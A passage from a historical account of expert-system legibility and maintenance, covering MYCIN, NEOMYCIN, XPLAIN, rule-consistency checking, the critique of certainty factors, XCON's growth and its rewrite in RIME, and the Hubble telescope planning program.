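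In NEOMYCIN, the reorganised version of MYCIN, he and Reed Letsinger wrote the strategy as separate rules that did not mention any disease. One of these was: if there are unusual causes, pursue them. It came after a rule about common causes, and the program recorded that this order was deliberate. A separate classification of diseases listed the unusual causes of each. When the program was considering bacterial meningitis, it looked up that list, found gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and pursued each in turn. An author could change the classification without touching the strategy, and the program could now state the strategy in general terms. (XCON's builders later separated control from other knowledge too, in a rewrite based on a method called RIME.)

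NEOMYCIN still had some hidden strategy. Clancey acknowledged that the order of its new rules implicitly made it consider diseases at the same level of the classification before more specific ones. He later noticed a drawback to replacing a broadly useful instruction, such as "ask general questions first", with the exact conditions under which it makes sense. If those conditions are, for example, being in a hurry and looking for a rare finding, the program needs more information and may no longer follow the instruction in cases where it would have helped.

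William Swartout worked on the missing support in the early 1980s, when he built XPLAIN at MIT. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He had found that translating the program's code into English described what it did but not why, because its programmers had left their reasons out of the code. XPLAIN therefore wrote the advice program itself. It started from facts about the field, such as which conditions cause which effects, and general methods, such as lowering the dose when a patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. It combined these into a working program and recorded every step.

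When a user asked why the program needed the blood potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the step that had produced the program's request. It could then explain that low potassium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, that digitalis does the same, and that the program therefore gives less digitalis when potassium is low. Swartout and his colleagues extended the approach in a successor, the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which kept the same kind of record and also separated out other knowledge, such as the definitions of terms.

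XPLAIN based these justifications on the same facts and methods it had used to write the code. Nobody had to write a reason for each rule afterwards, with the risk that it wouldn't match the program. But someone still had to write down the facts and methods, and XPLAIN could not justify those.

### Which explanations persuade people

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared three kinds of explanation in a laboratory. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system, which could provide a trace of its reasoning, a justification for it, or an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

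This fits Clancey's experience with students, since MYCIN provided traces and the main thing GUIDON lacked was justification. But the experiment was small, and it measured whether people accepted the advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. Ye and Johnson expected the results to carry over to other fields where decisions matter and are hard to check. In those fields, a convincing justification for a wrong conclusion could also do a lot of harm.

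Clancey and his colleagues had originally thought of a rule's justification as an objective record of why the rule is correct. By 1993 he called it a design rationale, an account that people construct to defend or improve a model, and thought that any number of rationalisations could be given for or against the same rule as circumstances changed. A useful rationale, in his view, would describe what had gone wrong when the previous version of the model was used. He had also given up hope that a more principled notation could stop the meanings of terms like "significance" from drifting, and considered this drift an inherent part of changing a knowledge base.

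Under this revision, legibility depends partly on the reader. Clancey cited Etienne Wenger's argument that a system is transparent only in relation to the practices of the people who use it. In 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. The second label suggests why other readers struggled with the printout. He still defended the division into strategy, structure and support.

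### Checking rules against one another

Clancey's work concerned knowledge missing from the rules. Another group at Stanford looked for mistakes in how the rules fitted together. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, described a checking program for ONCOCIN, the cancer treatment adviser that followed MYCIN. They defined four problems:

- Two rules conflict if they succeed in the same situation with conflicting results.
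- Two rules are redundant if they succeed in the same situation with the same result.
- One rule subsumes another if both have the same result but the second has extra conditions, so that whenever the second succeeds, the first does too.
- A rule is missing if some situation requires a conclusion and no rule provides it.

The checker first groups the rules that draw conclusions about the same thing in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one combination of drugs. For each group, it lists every combination of the facts that the rules test and marks which rules succeed for each combination.

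In their example, a builder had added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had introduced errors. The rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan and tested three facts: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Each fact had two possible values, so there were eight combinations. The checker found one combination where two rules gave the same dose, one where two rules gave different doses, and two with no rule at all. It ignored another pair of rules that gave different doses, because one of them was a default that applied only if the others failed.

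The team ran the checker while building ONCOCIN, and it suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Many of the conflicts and redundancies came from rules filed under the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues did not report how many errors they found, but they wrote that both the specialists and the engineers found the tables much easier to interpret than individual rules, and that the tables made the knowledge base easier to modify. This suggests that reading rules one at a time is not enough to understand a rule base, even when every rule is clear.

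The checker handles each group separately, so it can cope with a large rule base as long as the groups stay small. But the tables grow quickly with the number of facts. Ten facts with two values each would make 1,024 combinations. Many would be impossible, such as a pregnant man or an alcoholic infant, and an expert has to identify these. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a later program for Lockheed's expert systems that also looked for unnecessary conditions and for chains of rules that lead back to where they started.

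### One piece of evidence counted twice

ONCOCIN worked only with facts that were certain and stopped searching once one rule had supplied an answer, so a redundant rule did no harm until someone changed one copy and forgot the other. Suwa and colleagues pointed out that redundancy is worse in a system with certainty factors, because the engine counts the same evidence twice.

One of MYCIN's rules treats a low white blood cell count as evidence for *Pseudomonas*, with a strength of 0.5. Suppose an author adds a rule that does the same, also at 0.5, for a low count of neutrophils, the most common type of white blood cell. When both rules apply, MYCIN combines their strengths to get 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. But a patient with a low white cell count will usually have a low neutrophil count too, so the second test adds little to the first.

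In a hypothetical group of 125 patients, 25 have *Pseudomonas*. The white cell count is low in 20 of those 25 (80 per cent) and in 40 of the other 100 (40 per cent). A low count is therefore twice as common among patients with the infection, and 20 of the 60 patients with a low count (33 per cent) have it.

| How the neutrophil count relates to the white cell count | Patients low on both with *Pseudomonas* | Patients low on both without it | Chance of *Pseudomonas* |
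|---|---|---|---|
| Low in exactly the same patients | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Separate evidence, with the same 80% and 40% rates | 16 | 16 | 50% |

MYCIN's formula gives 0.75 in both cases, although in the first case the second test adds no information. Each rule may be reasonable on its own. The mistake comes from using them together, and whoever writes the second rule can avoid it only by knowing about the first.

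Heckerman and Horvitz, in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a conference paper from 1986, showed that this is a general problem. They began with Davis and King's claim that a builder can add or delete a rule without modifying any other, and argued that it combines two ideas. Syntactic modularity means that the system still runs after the change and the text of the other rules can stay as it is. Semantic modularity means that the other rules also remain valid. They accepted that rules have the first property. Rules that hold with certainty generally have the second as well, since no new rule can make it false that parallel lines never meet. (They set aside new rules that contradict old ones, which was the trouble at the parcel depot.)

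Uncertain rules are different. A certainty factor measures how much a piece of evidence should change belief in a hypothesis, and this can depend on what else is known. Heckerman and Horvitz wrote the certainty factor as CF(H, E, e), where H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence and e is everything known already. A rule has room for only one number, so it is semantically modular only if

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

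where ∅ means that nothing else is known. In other words, the evidence must have the same force whatever came before it.

They then worked out when this is true. Write λ for how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the example above, λ is 80/40 = 2. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis, one conversion that agrees with MYCIN's method is

CF = (λ − 1)/λ

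so λ = 2 gives a certainty factor of 0.5. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with λ = 2, have a combined λ of 2 × 2 = 4, which gives 0.75, the same figure that MYCIN's formula produces. The formula therefore treats the two findings as independent both among patients who have the disease and among patients who do not. The blood counts fail this test.

When there are more than two possibilities, the correct certainty factor for a rule can depend on what evidence came before, even if the pieces of evidence look independent. Suppose someone draws balls from one of three urns, putting each ball back. The first urn has equal numbers of white and black balls, the second has only white, and the third has only black. If each urn is equally likely, drawing a black ball first leaves the chance of the first urn at one in three, so the rule "if black, then the first urn" should have a certainty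 factor of 0. If the person has already drawn a white ball, the same black ball proves that it is the first urn, and the certainty factor should be 1. MYCIN had to choose between far more than three identities for an organism.

Rules also interfere when one finding has several possible causes. Heckerman and Horvitz borrowed a story from Kim and Pearl in which Mr Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing. On the drive home, he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. The alarm is now much weaker evidence of a burglary, even though the rule "if alarm, then burglary" has not changed.

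MYCIN's developers had met the same problem in medicine and handled it by adding conditions to rules. Clancey described a rule that takes a certain rash as evidence of *Neisseria* meningitis unless the patient has leukaemia, which can also cause the rash. The rule handles leukaemia because its writer thought of it. Each new disease that can cause the rash may require another condition, so adding knowledge about one disease can mean editing a rule about another.

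Heckerman and Horvitz proposed influence diagrams, which are closely related to Bayesian networks. An influence diagram has a point for each fact and an arrow wherever one fact directly affects another. The expert gives each fact's probability for every combination of the facts that point to it, so the probabilities for the alarm cover burglary and earthquake together. If Mr Holmes then realises that it is April Fools' Day and the neighbour may be joking, he adds one arrow to the phone call and revises only the probabilities for the call.

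The number of probabilities an expert must supply can grow exponentially with the number of arrows into a fact, though there are methods for estimating some of them. Before adding a new fact, the expert also has to reconsider what it affects and what affects it. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the earlier Bayesian programs were hard for users to follow because they did not try to capture an expert's reasoning steps. MYCIN's designers chose rules partly for that reason.

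The critique persuaded at least one of MYCIN's creators. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe described the limits of certainty factors and recommended networks based on probability as a promising alternative. Certainty factors had still been good enough for the ten meningitis cases in the blinded trial, where MYCIN performed about as well as specialists. The theoretical argument matters more for maintenance, because someone who adds an uncertain rule can't assume that the strengths of the existing rules are still right, and the text of those rules doesn't show which ones to recheck.

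### The cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, described a failure that would remain even if every rule were correct. He wrote that if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended, because nobody had treated the diarrhoea.

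McCarthy granted that a physician would presumably know this and look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thought programmers might be too quick to assume that a program's limits would mislead doctors. But the physician would have to know about cholera already to notice that the treatment was missing. If asked how it had reached its advice, MYCIN would accurately list the rules it had used. A justification in the style of XPLAIN might add, correctly, that tetracycline kills the organism. A consistency checker would report nothing, because it looks for gaps only among combinations of facts that the rules already test, and fluid loss would not be one of those facts.

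## XCON: from 250 rules to thousands, 1978 to 1984

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the first version of XCON, which he usually called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation, which named it XCON, began using the program regularly in January 1980. Digital's engineers had to keep its rules up to date while it was in use, because the company kept bringing out new components that required new entries and often new rules. MYCIN's builders never had to do this for physicians, because they retired its rules in 1978.

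### From a customer's order to a buildable computer

Most computer makers at the time sold a few standard systems with limited options. Digital let customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of its machines were one of a kind. *The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, explains that somebody therefore had to work out separately how to build each one. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program to do this, and had failed.

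XCON at first handled only one computer, the VAX-11/780. McDermott's technical report *R1* (1980) divided the task into two connected jobs. The first was to complete the order. For example, one controlling tape drive could serve up to seven others. If a customer ordered one controlling drive and eight others, XCON had to add a part that turned one of the eight into a second controlling drive.

The second job is to decide where everything goes. Circuit boards plug into backplanes, which are strips of slots mounted in a box. A box has room for five four-slot backplanes. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two of these, but not the second and third, because all the boards in a backplane must draw power from the same regulator. One regulator powers the first two positions and another powers the rest.

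A typical system had about 90 components. Digital offered about 420 for this computer, and XCON needed about eight properties of each, such as its voltage. McDermott kept these roughly 3,300 facts in a database outside the rules. As with MYCIN, the number of rules therefore understates the size of the knowledge base.

### Forward chaining with almost no search

McDermott wrote XCON in OPS4, a general-purpose rule language developed at Carnegie Mellon, and later moved it to a new version, OPS5. Both versions chain forward. The working memory starts empty and fills with descriptions of the ordered parts and the partly configured computer.

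OPS did not group rules, so McDermott grouped them himself. Each rule had conditions that let it apply only during one subtask, such as assigning power supplies. Some rules detected when a new subtask should begin and put a marker for it in working memory. Davis and King had distrusted heavy use of markers to coordinate particular rules. XCON depended on markers throughout, but each one switched on a whole group of rules, and the groups matched how Digital's experts already divided the work.

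XCON had 772 rules in April 1980. Its six top-level subtasks used 666 of them, and the other 106 produced the printed output.

| Subtask | Rules |
|---|---|
| Check the order and correct serious problems | 196 |
| Fill the processor cabinets | 87 |
| Fill the expansion cabinets with boxes and boards | 256 |
| Assign connection panels | 30 |
| Lay out the system on the floor | 61 |
| Choose the cables | 36 |

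These divided into 84 smaller subtasks with an average of about eight rules each. The grouping makes it much easier to predict which rules will compete. Without it, any of the 221,445 possible pairs among 666 rules might compete. With 84 groups of about eight rules, only about 2,350 pairs can. Rules in different groups can still affect one another through working memory, because a later subtask builds on what an earlier one has put there.

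XCON could usually commit to a step without going back, because its subtasks can be ordered so that each decision affects only parts it has not yet configured. McDermott had expected the program to test each proposed step before accepting it, but this was unnecessary. When fitting boards into boxes, XCON sometimes had to try several sequences, though its first attempt worked on 18 of 20 sample orders. Human configurers, especially novices, often had to undo earlier decisions.

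Configuring one of these orders took 1,056 rule applications on average, including those that produced the output. A trace that long is hard to read from beginning to end. But when XCON put a part in the wrong place, the subtask responsible was usually obvious, and McDermott found it quite easy to locate the rule from there.

### How a special case overrides a general rule

When one applicable rule matched everything in the working memory that another matched, and more besides, OPS chose the first. A similar preference for the more specific rule put the lithium battery on a plane. McDermott relied on it deliberately, to let exceptions override ordinary cases. Three of the rules for assigning power supplies show how this worked:

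- **Rule 2.** If a module of any type is in a known position in a cabinet, there is space for its power supply, and a power supply is available, then put the power supply in that space.
- **Rule 6.** If the module is a unibus adaptor, which connects peripheral devices, and the other conditions of Rule 2 hold, but no H7101 regulator is available, then add one to the order.
- **Rule 7.** If the module is a unibus adaptor, the other conditions of Rule 2 hold, and an H7101 regulator is available, then put both the power supply and the regulator in the cabinet.

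If the module is a unibus adaptor and the order has no spare regulator, Rule 6 adds one, and Rule 7 then installs it with the power supply. Rule 2's conditions also hold, but the engine runs Rule 7 instead.

Rule 2 is easy to read but misleading on its own. It covers modules "of any type" and mentions neither unibus adaptors nor regulators. If a maintainer deleted Rules 6 and 7, Rule 2 would install power supplies for unibus adaptors without the regulator they need. So a maintainer has to read the rest of a general rule's group to find out what the rule does, which is manageable when the group has eight or nine rules. The maintainer also has to read OPS code, because McDermott wrote the English versions for his readers and called them "rather free".

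### How the rule base grew

McDermott built the first version in about three person-months, after a few days of instruction and a close reading of two configuration manuals. It could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. The number of rules tripled over the next five months.

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Stage |
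|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration on simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for Digital's formal test |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | New capabilities and corrections added |
| About a year after delivery | 1,000 | Digital's staff able to take over maintenance |
| 1983 to early 1985 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |

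The first four figures are McDermott's. The last two come from *R1 And Beyond* by Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff. He gave it as a talk in 1983 and published an edited version in the winter of 1985, so his figure of 2,500 could date from any time in between.

The increase in 1979 came mostly from exceptions. Digital's experts could describe the subtasks clearly, but they could not list the unusual cases on demand. They typically assured McDermott that they had told him everything relevant, then saw one of XCON's configurations and asked how it could have done that. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once they had explained it.

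McDermott usually corrected XCON's mistakes by what he called rule splitting. He found the rule behind the mistake, asked the expert what should have happened and how to recognise such a case, then copied the rule and added a condition to the copy. Sometimes he also had to write rules to gather the information the new condition needed. He did not count the bad side effects of these changes, but reported that they were rare and usually confined to rules for the same subtask.

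### Fifty orders, then the factory

McDermott had promised Digital a program that would configure at least 75 per cent of orders correctly by the end of September 1979. In October and November, Digital tested it on its 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the results in batches of ten orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second, and about an hour on each of the others. After each batch, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the faults and reran the orders that had gone wrong.

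The experts found 12 mistakes in the 50 orders, so XCON configured at least 38 orders, or 76 per cent, correctly the first time. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that human configurers did not normally work out. The experts were impressed and concluded that at least one plant should start using the program regularly.

The test checked each order thoroughly but covered few of the orders a customer might place. When McDermott analysed 20 sample orders, he found that about a third of the rules never applied and another third applied every time. A modest set of orders can therefore leave many of the exceptional rules untested. The team also made corrections after each group of ten, so the program was better when it configured the last group than when it configured the first.

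At first the good results continued. By April 1980, XCON had configured more than 300 further orders, and experts had found only nine of the configurations unacceptable. But between May and December, staff at the plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. An engineer investigated each report, and the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- The database described a component incorrectly.
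- A configuration rule was wrong.
- A configuration rule was missing.
- Somebody had entered the order incorrectly.
- The configuration was correct, and the person reporting it was confused.

If each class accounted for exactly a fifth of the reports, wrong or missing rules affected about 16 per cent of orders and database errors another 8 per cent. The remaining reports, on 16 per cent of orders, had nothing to do with XCON's knowledge. Faults in the knowledge base therefore affected about a quarter of orders. People at Digital had expected XCON to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon after the test.

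McDermott attributed the disappointment to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Two changes may also have contributed: the average order had become considerably more complex by June, and a rewritten set of rules was replacing the one the experts had tested.

### The 1980 rewrite

The arrival of OPS5 prompted the rewrite. In OPS4, each condition in a rule was a list of symbols. In OPS5, a condition could name the properties it tested, such as a component's type or voltage, and ignore the rest. McDermott found the new rules easier to understand. Translating the old rules directly would have taken a few weeks. He and three colleagues spent about four person-months because they also reorganised the rules, as rapid growth had left the program untidy.

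| Change | Rules |
|---|---|
| OPS4 version | 750 |
| Removed: tests of whether a subtask had reached its goal | −100 |
| Removed: repeated requests for information from the database | −50 |
| Removed: redundant, over-specific or roundabout rules | −150 |
| Added: new capabilities | +25 |
| Added: replacements for code written outside the rules | +25 |
| OPS5 version | 500 |

The goal tests were left over from the plan to propose steps and then check them. A subtask was finished when none of its other rules applied, so there was nothing left to test. According to the 1980 report, 84 rules did nothing but close a subtask. McDermott admitted that they were "embarrassingly enough, completely unnecessary", since one general rule could replace them all.

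An OPS5 condition could match part of a component's description, so XCON no longer had to go back to the database for further details. It could fetch the whole description once and keep it in working memory.

The 150 rules in the third group are the most directly relevant to legibility. The team removed them by eliminating redundancy, replacing several rules with one general rule, and finding simpler ways to do easy things. Rule splitting may well have produced many of them. Each split leaves two nearly identical rules, and after enough splits it is hard to see what the copies have in common.

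The outside code performed two subtasks. McDermott had written it in LISP, a conventional programming language, because the experts swore they had told him everything relevant about those subtasks. They had not, so the team replaced the code with rules, which were easier to extend.

McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece is likely to make a knowledge base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand. He thought builders in areas like this one had no alternative, because experts reveal what they know only when they see mistakes. But once most of the knowledge is available, rewriting the program can make it much more intelligible. He expected XCON to need more than one rewrite. Digital later produced another version with the RIME method, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) compared it with the old one.

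Nobody measured how well maintainers understood the program before and after the 1980 rewrite. The rule counts still support McDermott's conclusion, since the team removed a third of the rules while adding capabilities. People reading the earlier version had been working through hundreds of unnecessary rules.

### New capabilities with almost no change to old rules

By December 1980 the rule base had grown from 500 rules to 850, and McDermott used this growth to defend the claim that builders can extend a rule-based system gradually. About 100 of the new rules added knowledge that the problem reports had shown was missing. The other 250 gave XCON three new abilities.

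One group of rules came from a complaint that surprised McDermott. XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But when a plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it could not use a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott and two Digital employees added about 50 rules that made XCON configure such orders a second time, leaving out the components whose prerequisites were missing. About a fifth of orders needed this second pass.

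*Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints*, by McDermott and Steele, describes another 100 or so rules for customers who bought many nearly identical computers and wanted them configured in a particular way. These rules detected situations in which a customer's requirement mattered, changed the working memory to satisfy it, and then let the ordinary rules continue. A further 100 rules arranged the cabinets in the customer's actual room. Previously XCON had put everything in a straight line, with no limit on the room's length.

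McDermott wrote that the second pass and the customer requirements needed "virtually no change to the rules already there", although nobody had planned for either. This is good evidence that a builder can add rules without rewriting old ones, but it comes from the program's designer, who did not report how many rules he had to edit.

It also fits his conclusion about the rewrite. A builder who can extend a program without touching its existing rules has little reason to tidy them, so duplicates and roundabout methods accumulate. The rules for customer requirements left the ordinary rules unchanged, but a maintainer could no longer predict a configuration from the ordinary rules alone, because other rules might already have altered the working memory.

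### Who could maintain it

The version that Digital tested had taken less than a person-year to write. To run and extend XCON, Digital set up a group of 12 people, five of whom maintained and developed the program. McDermott reported that they needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5 and could then make appropriate changes whenever a gap appeared. In October 1980, two members of the group extended XCON to another computer, the VAX-11/750. Configuring it required much of the same knowledge but involved some significantly different constraints.

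Polit described the same handover as successful but difficult. Most of the group taking over were engineers with no expertise in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Digital later had to train more people to maintain XSEL, a program that helped salespeople choose components, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system. To avoid repeating the experience, the company set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Changing the rules still took a trained specialist, even though an expert could discuss them in English.

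The VAX-11/780 was also an unusually suitable computer to start with. McDermott and a colleague nearly began with Digital's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and less specific constraints on how to combine them. He thought that Digital would probably never have adopted XCON if they had started there. In 1981 the company's own group was only beginning to extend XCON to the PDP-11.

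Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system would soon be obsolete if nobody updated it. When XCON had 2,500 rules, Digital was still continually modifying it for new options. McDermott did not expect this work to end, or the mistakes to stop. He worried that many of XCON's supporters thought of it as a program, which ought to have no bugs once it was finished, when they should have thought of it as an expert, who is never finished while alive.

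## XCON: the maintenance problem and the rewrite in RIME

By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Soloway and colleagues, who reported these figures, found XCON's performance satisfactory but wrote that it was becoming harder to change. Digital had responded by developing a new rule-based language, RIME, and was writing a successor to XCON in it.

Half of 6,200 rules is 3,100 a year, or about 60 a week. The figure doesn't separate new rules from edited or deleted ones, so it is unclear how much of this work was growth. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues described a similar program at AT&T in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993). They wrote that 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and that the knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain.

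XCON was hard to maintain partly because Digital kept releasing new products, and any program that configured them would have needed constant editing. XCON's rules also made each edit more work. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called its maintenance a "nightmare" and gave as a major reason that rules in large systems usually do not specify their function. They also thought that implicit conflict resolution made rules hard to predict.

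### A new rule that switches off an old one

Take an invented program that connects cabinets to the power supply in a computer room. At first it has one rule:

- **Rule A.** If a cabinet has no outlet, then assign it the nearest free outlet and order a power cable for it.

Disk drives turn out to need a separate circuit, so an engineer adds another:

- **Rule B.** If a cabinet has no outlet, it holds a disk drive, and a separate circuit has a free outlet, then assign it that outlet.

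Both rules qualify for a cabinet with a disk drive. The engine, like XCON's, applies the more specific rule, which is Rule B. The cabinet now has an outlet, so Rule A's condition no longer holds and the program never orders a cable. The engineer wanted to change only the choice of outlet. Rule A is unchanged and does not mention disk drives, and the trace lists Rule B without showing that Rule A would otherwise have applied.

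XCON's exceptions for power supplies relied on the same effect, but McDermott made sure that the special rule there did everything the general one did. The engineer here can do the same by copying the cable order into Rule B, but will then have to keep both copies up to date.

Now suppose that an ordinary cabinet and a disk cabinet are both waiting, and the last free outlet on the separate circuit happens to be the one nearest the ordinary cabinet. The preference for more specific rules doesn't help, because the two rules match different cabinets. Rule A may take the outlet first. To prevent this, the engineer adds a condition to Rule A: *and no cabinet with a disk drive is waiting for an outlet.*

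The engineer added this only to make Rule A wait, but someone who reads it a year later could reasonably conclude that disk drives have to receive power before anything else for electrical reasons. It also has an unintended effect when the separate circuit is full. Rule B then cannot apply, so the disk cabinet keeps waiting and Rule A cannot apply to any cabinet.

| Rules in use | Ordinary cabinet | Disk cabinet |
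|---|---|---|
| Rule A alone | Outlet and cable | Outlet and cable, perhaps on a shared circuit |
| Rules A and B | Outlet and cable | Separate outlet, no cable |
| Both rules edited, separate circuit has room | Outlet and cable | Separate outlet and cable |
| Both rules edited, separate circuit full | Nothing | Nothing |

### Conditions that only steer the program

Conditions like this also appear in working systems. Clancey had found them in MYCIN, where the patient's age came before alcoholism only to control the questions. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, printed several rules from a program called Transformation, which turns astronomers' proposals into detailed observing plans. Its authors wrote it in OPS5, the same language as XCON. One rule takes a pair of exposures off the list of those the telescope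 might perform together. In English, its conditions are roughly these:

1. The program is currently merging exposures, and its present task is to find possible merges.
2. A pair of exposures is on the list of possible merges.
3. The first exposure in the pair is an acquisition, which helps to point the telescope at its target.

Only condition 3 is about astronomy. Condition 1 concerns what the program is currently doing, and condition 2 concerns a list it keeps for its own use. OPS5 treats all three as patterns to match against working memory.

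A condition that controls when a rule fires is fairly easy to recognise if it names a goal or a task, as XCON's subtask markers did. The condition that made Rule A wait is harder to spot because it uses the same vocabulary as the facts about cabinets. A maintainer who mistakes such a condition for a fact may keep it after it has stopped being useful, and one who makes the opposite mistake may delete a fact that XCON needs to configure working computers.

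### What RIME was for

RIME separated control from the knowledge about computers. In the outlet example, this would mean writing "deal with disk cabinets first" as a procedural instruction and removing the waiting condition from Rule A. Rule A would then state only how to connect a cabinet, and a maintainer could look up the order of work separately.

Digital also divided the rules into modules so that its maintainers could specialise in part of the product range, as Wright and colleagues described. Each specialist had fewer rules to learn, but nobody would know the whole rule base, so the arrangement worked only to the extent that a change in one module did not affect the others.

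Bachant (1988) described RIME as a programming methodology and as groundwork for the more ambitious goal of building a tool to acquire XCON's knowledge. People at Digital understood XCON's task well enough for the program to perform well in daily use, but Bachant thought they didn't yet understand it fully enough to design such a tool. After about eight years of regular use and thousands of rules, Digital still needed to work out in general terms what kinds of knowledge configuration required. In the meantime, RIME was meant to help knowledge engineers design and develop their programs.

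CLASP, the system Yen and colleagues built, shows in more detail how a rule language can make control explicit. Every CLASP rule calls a named operation. For example, when the driver's door of a car is open, a rule calls the operation that displays the car's status. Separate pieces of code called methods carry out the operation in different ways. One warns of low tyre pressure and another of low brake fluid, each under its own conditions. The operation's definition specifies how to choose when several methods apply. For the car, the program should use all of them, since the driver needs every warning, but for another operation it might use only the most specific.

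Suppose the two outlet rules became methods for an operation called "connect a cabinet". A maintainer could list the methods and read the policy for choosing between them. If the policy were to use only the most specific method, the disk cabinet would still lose its cable. But an engineer adding the disk method would see the general method, with its cable order, in the same short list and would know that the new method would replace it.

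Some control in CLASP remained hidden. Unless the programmer specified otherwise, it broke ties between equally specific methods by choosing the most recently defined one, so the order in which people defined them could still affect the result. Yen and colleagues argued for the benefits with a simple example, but did not test whether maintainers of a program as large as XCON would make fewer mistakes.

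The evidence for RIME is similarly limited, because Soloway and colleagues evaluated its *potential* to make XCON easier to maintain while Digital was still writing the new version. Some of the authors worked at Digital, and one of them, Bachant, later published the 1988 account of RIME. A stronger test would have had maintainers make the same changes in both finished versions, then compared the time they took and the faults they introduced. It would also have needed to run for several years, since a new version starts out tidy, and XCON had quickly grown again after the 1980 rewrite.

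### What XCON was worth to Digital

XCON was useful despite being hard to change. According to Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. That accuracy would be a large improvement on 1980, when faults in the knowledge base affected about a quarter of orders, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of fault. The notes also say that XCON needed expensive rewriting, which Digital had good reason to pay for if the savings were anywhere near that estimate.

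By 1989, after a decade of work, XCON had grown from a single program into a core of configuration systems, as Barker and O'Connor describe in *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital*. Other builders later moved away from its rule-based method. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, places model-based configurators after rule-based ones such as XCON. Model-based configurators keep the description of the product separate from the knowledge of how to solve the configuration problem, which is close to what Digital was trying to achieve with RIME.

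### The Hubble rule base

The team behind Transformation, the Hubble planning program, had the same difficulties as XCON's maintainers, though its rule base was much smaller. The program went into operation in December 1985. Its main designer maintained the rules for eight months, then handed them to a member of the software group who had been little involved in the project. Few rule-based systems at the time were maintained by someone who had not built them.

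The rules were grouped into files by goal, with seven goals in all. Lindenmayer and colleagues found this useful up to a point. A maintainer adding a rule about merging exposures could follow several examples in the file, and if exposures merged wrongly, the fault was probably in that file. But the file did not show what else a new merging rule might affect later in the run. They called this a formidable problem for someone who did not already know the structure of the rule base.

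They proposed drawing a diagram that connects one rule to another if the first creates an entry in working memory that could match one of the second rule's conditions. Suppose R1 creates entries that R2 and R3 need, and R6 creates entries that R3, R4 and R5 need. A maintainer now adds a rule that removes both kinds of entry. The diagram shows that the new rule could disable R2, R3, R4 and R5, even though it does not mention any of them. Rule B disabled Rule A in this way when it gave the cabinet an outlet.

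The same drawing provides a measure of how entangled a rule base is. For n rules, the measure is the number of connections divided by n². A value of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other. Even a low value can leave a lot to check. With 1,000 rules, a value of 0.01 means 10,000 connections, an average of ten from each rule. Like MYCIN's lists of the rules that test an attribute, the drawing shows only which rules a change might affect. In 1987 the team had not yet written the program to produce the drawings.

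By the time Gerb, of the Space Telescope Science Institute, described the program in 1991, the Institute had given up on OPS5. The rules had grown to almost 1,000 and took up more than 100,000 lines. To predict which rule would run next, a developer had to understand the whole rule base, which Gerb called "a hopeless undertaking". When the output was wrong, developers found it very hard to tell which rule was responsible. They often had to watch the trace as the program ran and stop it from time to time to see whether the fault had appeared. McDermott had found it quite easy to locate a faulty rule in XCON, but he was working with a few hundred rules that he had mostly written himself.

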